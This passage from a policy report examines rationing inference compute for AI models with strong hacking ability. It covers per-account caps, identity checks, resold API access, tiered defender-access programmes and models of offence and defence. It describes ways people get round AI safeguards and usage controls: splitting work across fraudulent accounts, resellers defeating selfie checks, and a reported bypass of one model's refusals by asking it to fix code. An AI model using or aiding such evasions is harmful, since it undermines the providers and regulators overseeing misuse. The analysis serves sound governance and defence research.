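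How much trouble the cap causes depends mainly on how hard it is to get another account. If a task needs N tokens, the cap is b tokens per account, and each extra identity costs c, the cap adds

(N/b − 1) × c

to the user's costs. In this example that is 19c. If opening an account takes only an email address, c is close to zero and the cap stops nobody who is determined. If each identity costs $10, the cap adds $190, about as much as the low estimate for the tokens themselves. If each costs $500, it adds $9,500, which would put off many small criminals but few well-funded groups.

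A provider could tighten the cap instead. At 250,000 tokens per account, the user would need 200 accounts and would pay 199c, roughly ten times as much, but the cap would also make the model useless for most serious programming. Better identity checks raise the cost to attackers without shrinking everyone's allowance, so how well the limit works depends on how good the checks are.

Most accounts today involve only weak identity checks. Ansari rates "authenticated account identity" as ready to use but distinguishes it from the fuller customer checks that regulators require of banks. A provider can trace every request to an account without knowing who holds it or whether that person holds other accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that Anthropic now applies a stronger check to some users, asking for photo identification and a live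 selfie.

Such checks burden honest people who have no suitable documents or don't want to give an AI company a scan of their face. The rule is also harder to apply to organisations. A firm with twenty programmers legitimately has twenty accounts and can pool them. If the provider caps the firm as a whole, a firm of two gets the same allowance as a firm of two thousand unless the provider also verifies how many staff each has.

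### Resold access

People already trade in access to other people's accounts. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, although Anthropic and OpenAI ban the use of their models in China. The sellers advertise openly. The description comes from an earlier investigation, The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which attributes the count to one of the building's occupants. This evidence shows that sellers don't need to hide, but gives little idea of the size of the trade.

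According to Just Security, Anthropic revealed in February that three Chinese AI developers had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on its answers. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. If each exchange used 3,000 tokens, the average account would have used about 2 million tokens, and a cap of 2.5 million would not have stopped it. Collecting answers is also the easiest kind of work to split across accounts, because no exchange depends on another. Anthropic did detect the coordinated accounts, but only after they had collected a great many answers.

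Resale weakens caps further because it spreads the cost of getting past an identity check. Someone who needs twenty accounts for one attack has to pay for all of them, but a reseller can use the same accounts to serve many customers, so each customer pays only a fraction of the cost per account. Tom's Hardware reports that resellers have found ways past even the photo and selfie checks.

They also undercut the official price. With a discount of 90 per cent, the 50-million-token task would cost $20 to $100. But buyers may not get the model they paid for. Tom's Hardware describes an audit of 17 resale services by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, which found that many had substituted other models. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test on which the real model scored nearly 84 per cent. An attacker who needs the strongest model for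 a long operation risks getting a weaker one that might fail partway through. This makes resold access less valuable to attackers but not worthless, since careful buyers can test what they have bought.

Resold access has reached people who carry out attacks. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning about AI agents used for hacking, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen more such attacks since September. It attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the interface through which other programs use a model.)

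The agency gave no breakdown between resold access and open models. If most attackers use open models, stricter identity checks at Anthropic or OpenAI would make little difference to them. The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and that AI gave attackers more speed and persistence at lower cost but no new capability. Such attackers need many cheap tokens from an adequate model more than they need the best model with its largest compute budget. Rationing the strongest models targets more ambitious attackers, and the warning is not evidence of how well it would work against them.

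Governments can pursue resellers directly, and Feldman argues that the United States already has the tools to do so. Prosecution would make reselling riskier for sellers within reach of American or allied courts, but the United States would find it hard to prosecute a seller in Beijing whose customers are also there.

### How ready the controls are

Ansari's *Beyond Training* is the fullest study so far of whether limits on inference are technically feasible. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying that the monitoring is honest, and enforcing rules. It classes fifteen as "currently deployable", meaning at least one major provider already runs the basic technology as a commercial product. These fifteen include nearly everything a provider needs to ration compute, such as counting tokens, tracing requests to accounts, setting different limits for different customers, and suspending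 customers who break the rules.

Most of the gaps are in proving to outsiders that the provider has followed the rules. Ansari expects that providers will need two or three years before they can offer hardware-backed evidence that a particular model ran in a sealed environment. Mathematical proofs that a stated computation produced a given answer work for small models but are still far too slow for large ones. No provider measures energy use per request in a form that a regulator could use. A company could therefore start rationing immediately, but for now a government would largely have to rely on the company's own account of the results.

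Technology that is ready may still fail against someone trying to defeat it. Ansari rates each mechanism against opponents with low, medium and high resources:

| Opponent who uses the service as a customer | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Low resources | 13 |
| Medium resources | 6 |
| High resources, such as an intelligence service | 3 |

Rate limits are likewise judged adequate only against the least capable opponents, and at most partly effective against stronger ones. So a ration enforced with today's tools would hold back casual misusers but work least well against the attackers who could do the most with 50 million tokens.

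These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari chose the more pessimistic rating when in doubt. The broad decline from weak opponents to strong ones is probably more reliable than any single number.

The law is less developed than the technology. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, but it sets no threshold for inference. A threshold of that size would be useless for individual users in any case. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would use

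2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 10¹⁹ operations

for 50 million tokens. That is a millionth of the Act's threshold.

A law that did reach individual users would have to deal with privacy. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveilling communications, and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy law would allow the detailed monitoring that effective enforcement requires. Jurisdiction is another difficulty. A user in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which runs it in a data centre in a third on chips designed in a fourth. Any of the four governments might object to a ration set by another.

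### Rules for cloud companies and chips

An AI company's limits cover only its own models. Someone who rents chips and runs a downloaded model on them doesn't need the company's permission. Governments could extend rationing to these users by regulating the chips or the cloud companies that rent them out.

Cloud companies already have most of the records needed to enforce limits on compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that they log which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. One proposal would have them add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Ansari rates billing records as ready to use and customer identity checks as feasible in the near term. As with accounts, a customer refused by one cloud company can divide the work among several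 others, possibly in different countries, so the companies would have to share information about their customers.

Limiting chip-hours is also a crude way to ration inference, because without more information a cloud company couldn't restrict what customers used them for. Classifiers based on power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers weren't trying to hide it. Telling a defender's inference from an attacker's is much harder, since both may run the same model on the same chips and even search the same software for the same flaws.

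A meter inside the chip would also cover machines that people own. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks on the chip hold an allowance that shrinks with each computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand of these blocks, each with up to 40,000 transistors, would add only about half a per cent to the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 chip.

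No working prototype of a metered chip exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough of the chips in use have the meter, so a ration that relied on it would be five and a half to eight years away. Current chips have counters that record how many operations they perform, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and someone who controls the machine can interfere with them. A metered chip would also count a hospital's computations in the same way as a criminal's. A government that wanted to favour the hospital would still have to check identities in order to issue it a larger licence.

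Export controls are the main limit on chips that governments enforce, and their record is mixed. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that American controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power. It also describes Chinese developers making up part of the shortage by smuggling chips and remotely using hardware abroad. The controls have reduced the total compute available to China, but they can't determine which users there get what remains.

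### Inference in many data centres

Ord raises the more general difficulty that inference is harder to monitor than training. Training a leading model has usually required a very large number of chips in close communication, so regulators could look for a few enormous data centres. Inference can be spread over many smaller ones, because one user's request doesn't depend on another's. A regulator who watched only the largest sites could miss most inference.

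Ansari's *Beyond Training* describes developments that make this easier. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the traffic between chips, and some networks already split a single request among computers in different places. Efficiency gains also reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability each year, so a monitoring rule based on today's amounts would soon miss users who reach that level with less.

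However, this matters much less for the strongest closed models. A data centre needs a copy of a model's parameters to run it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give copies of their best models only to facilities they own or to partners they choose. Wherever the chips are, each request still passes through a service that the developer or its partner controls and can meter. A thief who stole the parameters could run the model without being metered, so the limit also depends on the developer's security, as does any restriction on who may use the model.

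Even closed models can have several sellers. Customers can get Claude from Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and each company keeps its own accounts and sets its own limits. To cap each person's use of Claude rather than each account's, the three companies would have to combine their records. Coordinating a few large firms is far easier than finding every suitable chip in the world, so a ration can cover the best closed models while leaving out open ones. Its value then depends on how far ahead the closed models are.

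The same arrangement gives the developer a great deal of power. Nearly all the controls Ansari studied need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. In his 60 ratings of controls against an uncooperative operator, he found them adequate in only 11, none of which involved an operator with the resources of a state. A developer can enforce a ration on its customers fairly well, but outsiders have few ways to stop it from exempting itself or a favoured government, which was Ord's greatest worry about unequal access.

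## Who gets preferential access now, and who is left out

A provider that can meter its users must still decide who should get more. Since February 2026, several AI companies have run programmes that give selected defenders special treatment. These programmes offer some evidence about who is admitted, who is left out, and whether admission brings more compute.

### The differential access proposal

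Differential access means arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, introduced the term in May 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers three approaches, which get stricter as a model's hacking ability grows:

- Promote access suits weaker models. The developer releases the model openly, or encourages defenders to use it by offering early access, discounts and technical help.
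- Manage access suits models that could do moderate harm. The developer checks who people are and gives them different abilities. A major software company might get a model that will carry out a whole attack, a smaller security firm one that will only demonstrate a flaw, and the public one that refuses both.
- Deny by default suits models that would give a criminal gang the hacking power of a state. Only a handful of defenders use the model directly. Its operator might also run it on behalf of others, for example by staging a mock attack on a company and reporting the weaknesses.

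IAPS would rate a model's hacking ability from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), using its highest score in any area. A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another would be rated 5.

Defenders also get ratings for criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them, and maturity, meaning how secure they already are and how readily they could use AI. Apple and Microsoft rate high on both. Many power companies are just as critical but have little capacity to adopt new tools. Independent security researchers have the skill, but few people depend on their systems. IAPS would serve the critical organisations first. It expects independent researchers to be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly becomes more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

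Compute is a small part of the IAPS plan. IAPS suggests reserving inference compute and raising rate limits for chosen defenders, which would be a form of compute rationing. It also lists limits on inference compute as one way to restrict other users, but considers them crude because they make a model worse at everything, not just hacking. The capability curves support that concern, since a cap that interrupts ordinary software repairs can still leave a strong model able to exploit a single flaw.

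### One model under two names

Anthropic's programme began close to denial by default. In April 2026 the company decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that this was much like the "rapid response force" of major software companies that IAPS had proposed a year earlier.

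In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It made the selection itself after working with existing partners, the security industry and the US government.

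A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5. The security news site teiss reports an example from Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic. If a student asks Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in a piece of software, it refuses, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 does not block such requests.

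The two versions have the same underlying ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest pair as "the same underlying model". On a test of scientific work at a command line, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. So outside the blocked subjects, the public gets nearly everything that members get.

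In October Anthropic opened Mythos to many more people through the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as investigating attacks, analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access is only for organisations, with up to 75 users each. It adds penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and writing the attack code this requires. Specialized Access, with up to 25 users, allows tests on systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews every application for this top tier with the US government, and has moved the existing Glasswing members into it.

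### OpenAI, Google and Z.ai

OpenAI chose wider access from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its first model rated "high" for hacking risk. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has tiers named Blue and Red. Individuals and organisations can apply, and OpenAI reviews each request based on the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how far the applicant could strengthen security for others. For individuals, it also considers whether they protect their accounts with hardware security keys.

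Members mostly get fewer refusals. OpenAI published an example in which a user asks GPT-5.5 to build an attack on a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for making websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a website runs the flawed version of React. With Trusted Access, the same model builds a vulnerable test server and the attack to try on it. Attacking a live website requires another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. This model will agree to more requests, but according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5.5 Cuts Refusals for Verified Cyber Workflows*, it isn't expected to outperform GPT-5.5 overall.

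Google's Fairwind Program, launched in September, is open only to organisations. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says that governments, operators of essential services and major technology platforms get priority, and that the program has more than 650 partners. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model that runs inside CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with ordinary public models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds that Google runs background checks on applicants, forbids them to share or resell access, and allows only their own security teams to use the model.

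In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks to release the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, the parameters people need to run it themselves, because the model was so capable at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. After that, anyone would be able to download it. Z.ai did not select who would get access, and it would have no way to check who downloaded the model.

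### How much extra compute members get

None of these arrangements is mainly a compute ration.

| Arrangement | What members get that others don't | Extra inference compute for members |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Glasswing and verification tiers | Mythos, and answers that Fable blocks | Free credits for some; otherwise the same limits as other customers |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer refusals, and in some cases a more permissive model | $10 million in grants at launch |
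| Google's Fairwind Program | A Gemini model specialised for security | None announced |
| Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 | Nothing, since there are no members | None |

Anthropic applies the same usage limits to Mythos as to Fable. On one of its larger personal plans, a verified defender can use up to half the weekly allowance on the two models combined, and an unverified customer can use the same amount on Fable. The fifth versions of both models also cost the same per token at launch. Two customers on the same plan therefore get the same compute, and verification changes only which questions the model will answer. Members of Anthropic's programme can also pay double for a faster version of Mythos 5.2, but this doesn't increase their allowance.

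The free credits come closer to a ration. In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and set the later price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those prices, a run of 50 million tokens would cost between $1,250 and $6,250, so the credits could pay for between 16,000 and 80,000 runs, or at least 320 for each of the first 50 or so members if divided evenly. The credits guaranteed those organisations a large amount of compute because of who they were, as a ration might.

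Anthropic has since added smaller funds. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, and StateScoop reports up to $15 million for U.S. state, local, tribal and territorial governments. OpenAI's $10 million, reported in The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber, Gates Its Most Capable Security Model* (2026), is smaller still.

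These grants raise some defenders' budgets without lowering anyone else's limit. No company in the table caps ordinary customers' tokens for failing or skipping a check. The programmes therefore restrict access to models and provide some free compute. They can still test whether a company can choose the right people, which it would also have to do to ration compute.

### A few hundred members or hundreds of thousands

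The best argument for a short list is that every account is a possible leak. Suppose that one approved account in a thousand belongs to an attacker or is taken over by one. With 200 accounts, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 200,000 accounts, the provider should expect about 200 leaks. A short list can also protect many people who aren't on it. When Microsoft fixes security flaws in Windows, or the Linux Foundation helps fix them in Linux, everyone who installs the update benefits.

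The world has far more software than 200 organisations can check. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. OpenAI makes the same case for what it calls "proportional safeguards and access", quoted in Enterprise AI World. A provider that expects 200 leaks has to limit what each account can do and spot misuse quickly, which is the purpose of tiers, security keys and stored records of use. Broad access with these controls seems better for everyday defensive work, but a short list is easier to justify for the tools a red team uses, where one leak could do serious harm.

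Anthropic also spreads the benefits of Mythos without letting more people use it directly. Its Claude Security product runs Mythos over a company's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't instruct Mythos themselves, so they can't ask it to write an attack. This is close to IAPS's idea of an operator who runs a dangerous model on behalf of others. Customers still pay the standard token rate.

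The case for open release is strongest for small teams and volunteer maintainers. They don't have to prove anything to a company, they can keep confidential code on their own machines, and nobody can withdraw the model later. But attackers get the model on the same day and can train away its safeguards. Two weeks also gives defenders little time to prepare, since IAPS estimates that even a fast repair often takes weeks or months to reach users.

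Open release does not make compute free either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most volunteers would have to rent the hardware or pay a company to run the model for them.

### A maintainer, a hospital and a penetration tester

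Anthropic's Defense Access is open to people who maintain widely used open-source software alone and unpaid. They need a paid plan, have to pass an identity check, and should hear back within about two days. OpenAI also accepts individuals. Google's programme doesn't suit these maintainers, because it takes organisations and restricts the model to their internal security teams.

A maintainer who is approved for access still has to pay for it. Subscribers to Anthropic's cheapest paid plan can use Mythos only if they buy extra usage. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a run of 50 million tokens costs between $400 and $2,000. The $35 million open-source fund goes to organisations that help maintainers, so a maintainer may have to wait for one of them to offer help. A guaranteed compute budget would help these maintainers more than another permission would.

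A hospital with no security staff has the opposite problem. It is obviously important, and Google names healthcare among its priorities, but Google lets members give the model only to internal security teams. For its lowest tier, Anthropic asks organisations to confirm basic protections, such as a second login step, and to describe their security work. Even if the hospital got access, nobody there could judge what the model found. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that places like this need trained people, money and time to build trust in new tools, and suggest sending engineers to work at these organisations.

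A security company that already has access and serves many customers would help the hospital more than extra tokens, which would do little for it. Anthropic lets such companies use the model for customers after a separate approval, provided that their own staff run it and check the results before the customer sees them. Google funds 35 clinics that give free security help. They have served more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities on $36 million, which is less than $29,000 per organization.

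Penetration testers are the hardest applicants to distinguish from attackers, because they do the same things with permission. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a testing firm for proof such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. A skilled tester who works alone may therefore not qualify as a firm, and individuals can get only Defense Access. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says that high demand is causing delays.

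A dishonest tester could have both a certificate of skill and a client's reference for past work. Anthropic therefore normally requires members to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse. This gives it a second chance to catch someone it missed when reviewing applications, but it may conflict with testers' promises of confidentiality to their clients.

In each case the checks work best for established organisations with documentation. They probably keep out many casual attackers, but they also keep out some useful defenders. Other defenders get access but can't afford it or can't use it. A compute ration that copied these checks would have the same gaps.

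### When a government overrules the developer

Anthropic's June expansion included organizations outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. RTTNews also lists the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom.

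Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

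Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the grounds for the order. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company checked the results and found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government may have known more than it told Anthropic, so the company's account isn't enough to judge whether the order was justified.

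The government's order shows how blunt such restrictions can be. American defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and hundreds of millions of people who used Fable for unrelated work lost access too. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so NATO and the others could in principle have kept that older model. When the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, a set of American organisations got it back first. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, reports that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to American organisations in September. An ally that Anthropic had judged important enough to include could lose access because of nationality alone.

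There is still a good case for governments to lead. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, argue that AI companies can't see the whole threat, while the government has secret intelligence and knows which systems its own work depends on. Only the government can repair the software it owns. Companies also tend to offer their most expensive models, and the two estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. They want federal officials to negotiate agreements with developers that guarantee access for agencies, contractors and essential services, and that cover cheap models as well as the best. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* would add grants, training and tests of how well models perform at cyber defense.

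Agreements made in advance would be far less disruptive than a sudden order on a Friday evening. They could also include a set amount of inference compute, making them a form of rationing. But they would put American agencies and infrastructure first by design. A foreign hospital or telephone company would still depend on a government that has no obligation to it, which strengthens the case abroad for open models that no one can withdraw.

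### Whether the lists favour large firms

Ten of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners were companies, nearly all of them very large, and the other was the Linux Foundation. Some, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. If Mythos improves their products, rivals without it may lose customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new competitive advantage in the security industry, one that AI companies help to distribute. IAPS had warned that tiered access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and might lead to lawsuits.

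Anthropic's main reply is that a flaw in these companies' software endangers everyone who uses it. That justifies giving Apple and Microsoft the model to check their own code. It is a weaker reason to favour one security vendor over another, since either might have protected its customers equally well. Anthropic can also point to the $4 million it donated to open-source security groups at the launch, the later funds, and the opening of Defense Access to individuals in October, but by then the first members had had a Mythos model for about six months.

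Outsiders have trouble judging whether the choices were fair. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. A public list would show thieves whose passwords to steal, but without one, nobody outside can check whether the members are those whose failure would hurt the most people, or whether Anthropic's customers and investors were more likely to get access.

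Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic also reviews the new application. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. IAPS suggests an independent body could run the checks, especially where an applicant competes with the developer. Anthropic wrote in April that such a body might be the ideal home for its large security projects in the medium term. An independent body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants and publish how many applicants of each size and country it accepts, without naming them.

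## Whether more inference compute helps defenders more than attackers

A programme can admit the right defenders and still achieve little, because attackers can use similar models to search the same software. Extra compute helps defence only if defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Whether they do depends on how much software each side has to search and how many flaws defenders repair after finding them.

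### Withers on expensive inference

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, begins with a reason to expect AI to favour defence. Automated security tools have usually cost almost nothing to run, so a company with a virus scanner can run it on every machine it owns, at all hours. Because defenders have far more to protect than any one attacker has to attack, cheap automation has on balance helped them more.

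Expensive inference could remove that advantage. If the best results need a large token budget for every program, the defender's costs grow with the number of programs, while an attacker can pick a few and search those thoroughly. Withers compares this to the economics of human hackers, who are too costly for a defender to use on everything but affordable for an attacker with one target.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 programs and an attacker needs to break into only one of them. With a tool that costs $1 per program, the company pays $1,000 to check everything and the attacker pays $10 to check ten. At $5,000 per program, the company pays $5 million and the attacker pays $50,000. The company spends a hundred times as much as the attacker in both cases, but it can easily afford this only at the lower price.

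The argument also depends on flaws continuing to turn up. If one thorough search found every flaw, the company could pay once and be safe until its code changed. Withers thinks complex software contains so many flaws that better tools will keep finding more for the foreseeable future, at least while people write software the way they do now.

He says the argument holds only if the best tools keep gaining from extra inference, and that it matters most against well-funded attackers. He gives it so much space because the consequences would be serious, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that AI helps defenders. AISI's later results support the condition about extra inference for long attacks on networks, but much less for individual flaws.

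If Withers is right, equal compute budgets favour attackers, and defenders need more compute to keep up, possibly much more. In the example, a company with twenty times the attacker's budget could search 200 programs thoroughly but would leave the other 800 unchecked.

### Outspending attackers and sharing the cost

Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concludes from AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview that defenders must spend more tokens finding ways into a system than attackers will. He puts the cost of one 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten attempts, and notes that the models were still making progress at that token limit. He likens this contest to cryptocurrency's "proof of work", in which computers compete by doing expensive calculations and cleverness isn't rewarded. On this view, cheaper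 tokens wouldn't help defenders, because attackers would buy more of them too, up to the market value of a break-in.

AISI's test only weakly supports such a general rule. It measured how far agents got through one network, not how many tokens a defender would need to secure it. A defender who blocks a step that attackers can't bypass also blocks every step after it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that attackers often have to take several actions, each of which could expose them.

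The programmer antirez objects that model quality matters more than the number of tokens, citing a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that combines a missing check with a number that overflows its allotted space. Weak models report the missing check, which is harmless alone, but fail to connect it to the overflow, so running them more often would only produce more reports of the same kind. If antirez is right, defenders gain more from early access to a better model than from a larger compute budget on an old one, and restricting access to the model would help them more than rationing compute.

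Breunig doesn't mention Withers, but his argument addresses part of Withers's worry. Much of the software that companies run is shared, so they can share the cost of searching it. If 10,000 companies use the same open-source library and a thorough search costs $125,000, each would pay $12.50, and a single repair would protect them all. Breunig uses this to argue against a fashion among programmers for having AI write private replacements for shared libraries, because a company that did so would have to pay for the whole search itself.

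He concedes that popular software also attracts more spending by attackers. If an attacker could earn $1,000 from each victim, a flaw in that library would be worth up to $10 million, against $1,000 for a flaw in one company's private code. But the users' combined losses grow at the same rate, so popularity doesn't favour the attacker as long as users pay their share. Many won't, because each benefits whether or not it contributes, and a volunteer maintainer can't bill them. Some AI companies already give open-source projects free compute, which makes up for part of what the users fail to pay.

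Organisations can't pool the cost of checking a system that only one of them has. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that AI makes it worthwhile to attack niche and custom systems that attackers used to ignore because each one took so much manual work. A hospital's arrangement of servers, accounts and permissions is one of a kind, so the hospital has to pay for checking it alone.

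### What happens as both sides spend more

Breunig's rule is about which side spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the amount also matters, even when both sides spend the same. In their model a system has N flaws. The defender finds D of them at random and the attacker finds A. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed, so the expected number is

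A × (N − D) / N.

If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender hasn't found, because the two have probably found different ones. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and reaches zero if each finds all ten. Growing investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because the attacker can go through the gap.

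Withers's worry applies to the early stage of this process. If a system has far more flaws than either side can afford to find, both sides stay in that stage and extra spending keeps helping the attacker. For software that many people share, pooled spending is one way to reach the later stage.

The model makes the strong simplifying assumptions that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which they think automated tools might cause. The model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. This assumption matters most for rationing, because compute helps the defender find flaws but does not guarantee that they get fixed.

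Suppose that the defender repairs only a share f of the flaws it finds, and that each side finds x of the N. The attacker can then expect

x × (1 − f × x/N)

usable flaws. This number starts to fall only once x passes N/(2f). If f is below one half, that point lies beyond N, and the attacker's position keeps improving however much both sides search. In this model, then, defenders have to repair more than half of what they find before heavier spending on both sides can ever turn in their favour.

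Few experiments pit AI attackers against AI defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a contest in which agents running on the same model attacked and defended computers. Defending agents succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time when they had to keep the service running, and 15.2 per cent when they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' success rate. Equal access to AI gave neither side a clear advantage, which fits the case for unequal access but doesn't show how much extra compute would have helped.

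### A worked illustration

A small model of a single flaw shows how much depends on repair. The search efforts in it are invented, and only the low repair rate comes from data. The chance that the flaw stays open and an attacker finds it is

(1 − f(1 − e^−D)) × (1 − e^−A).

D and A now stand for the defender's and the attacker's search effort, and f is the share of discovered flaws that somebody repairs before an attacker arrives. The first bracket is the chance that the flaw is still open, and the second is the chance that the attacker finds it. For both sides, each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. A defender has a 63 per cent chance of finding the flaw when D is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when D is 4.

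| Defender's search (D) | Share repaired (f) | Attacker's search (A) | Chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 14% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.5 | 38.4% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.5 | 37.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.05 | 5% |

For a defender who repairs everything it finds, quadrupling the search cuts the risk from 14 per cent to under 1 per cent. For a defender who repairs only 4 per cent of what it finds, quadrupling the search cuts the risk by about half a percentage point, and even a perfect search would leave it near 38 per cent. Raising that defender's repair rate to just over 6 per cent would reduce the risk as much as quadrupling the search.

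Cutting the attacker's effort tenfold helps the slow repairer far more, lowering the risk to about 5 per cent. So when repairs are scarce, most of the benefit of a ration would have to come from limiting attackers rather than from giving defenders extra tokens. But a tenfold cut is a lot to expect from limits that determined users can get round, and it wouldn't hinder attackers who can exploit known weaknesses without searching for new ones.

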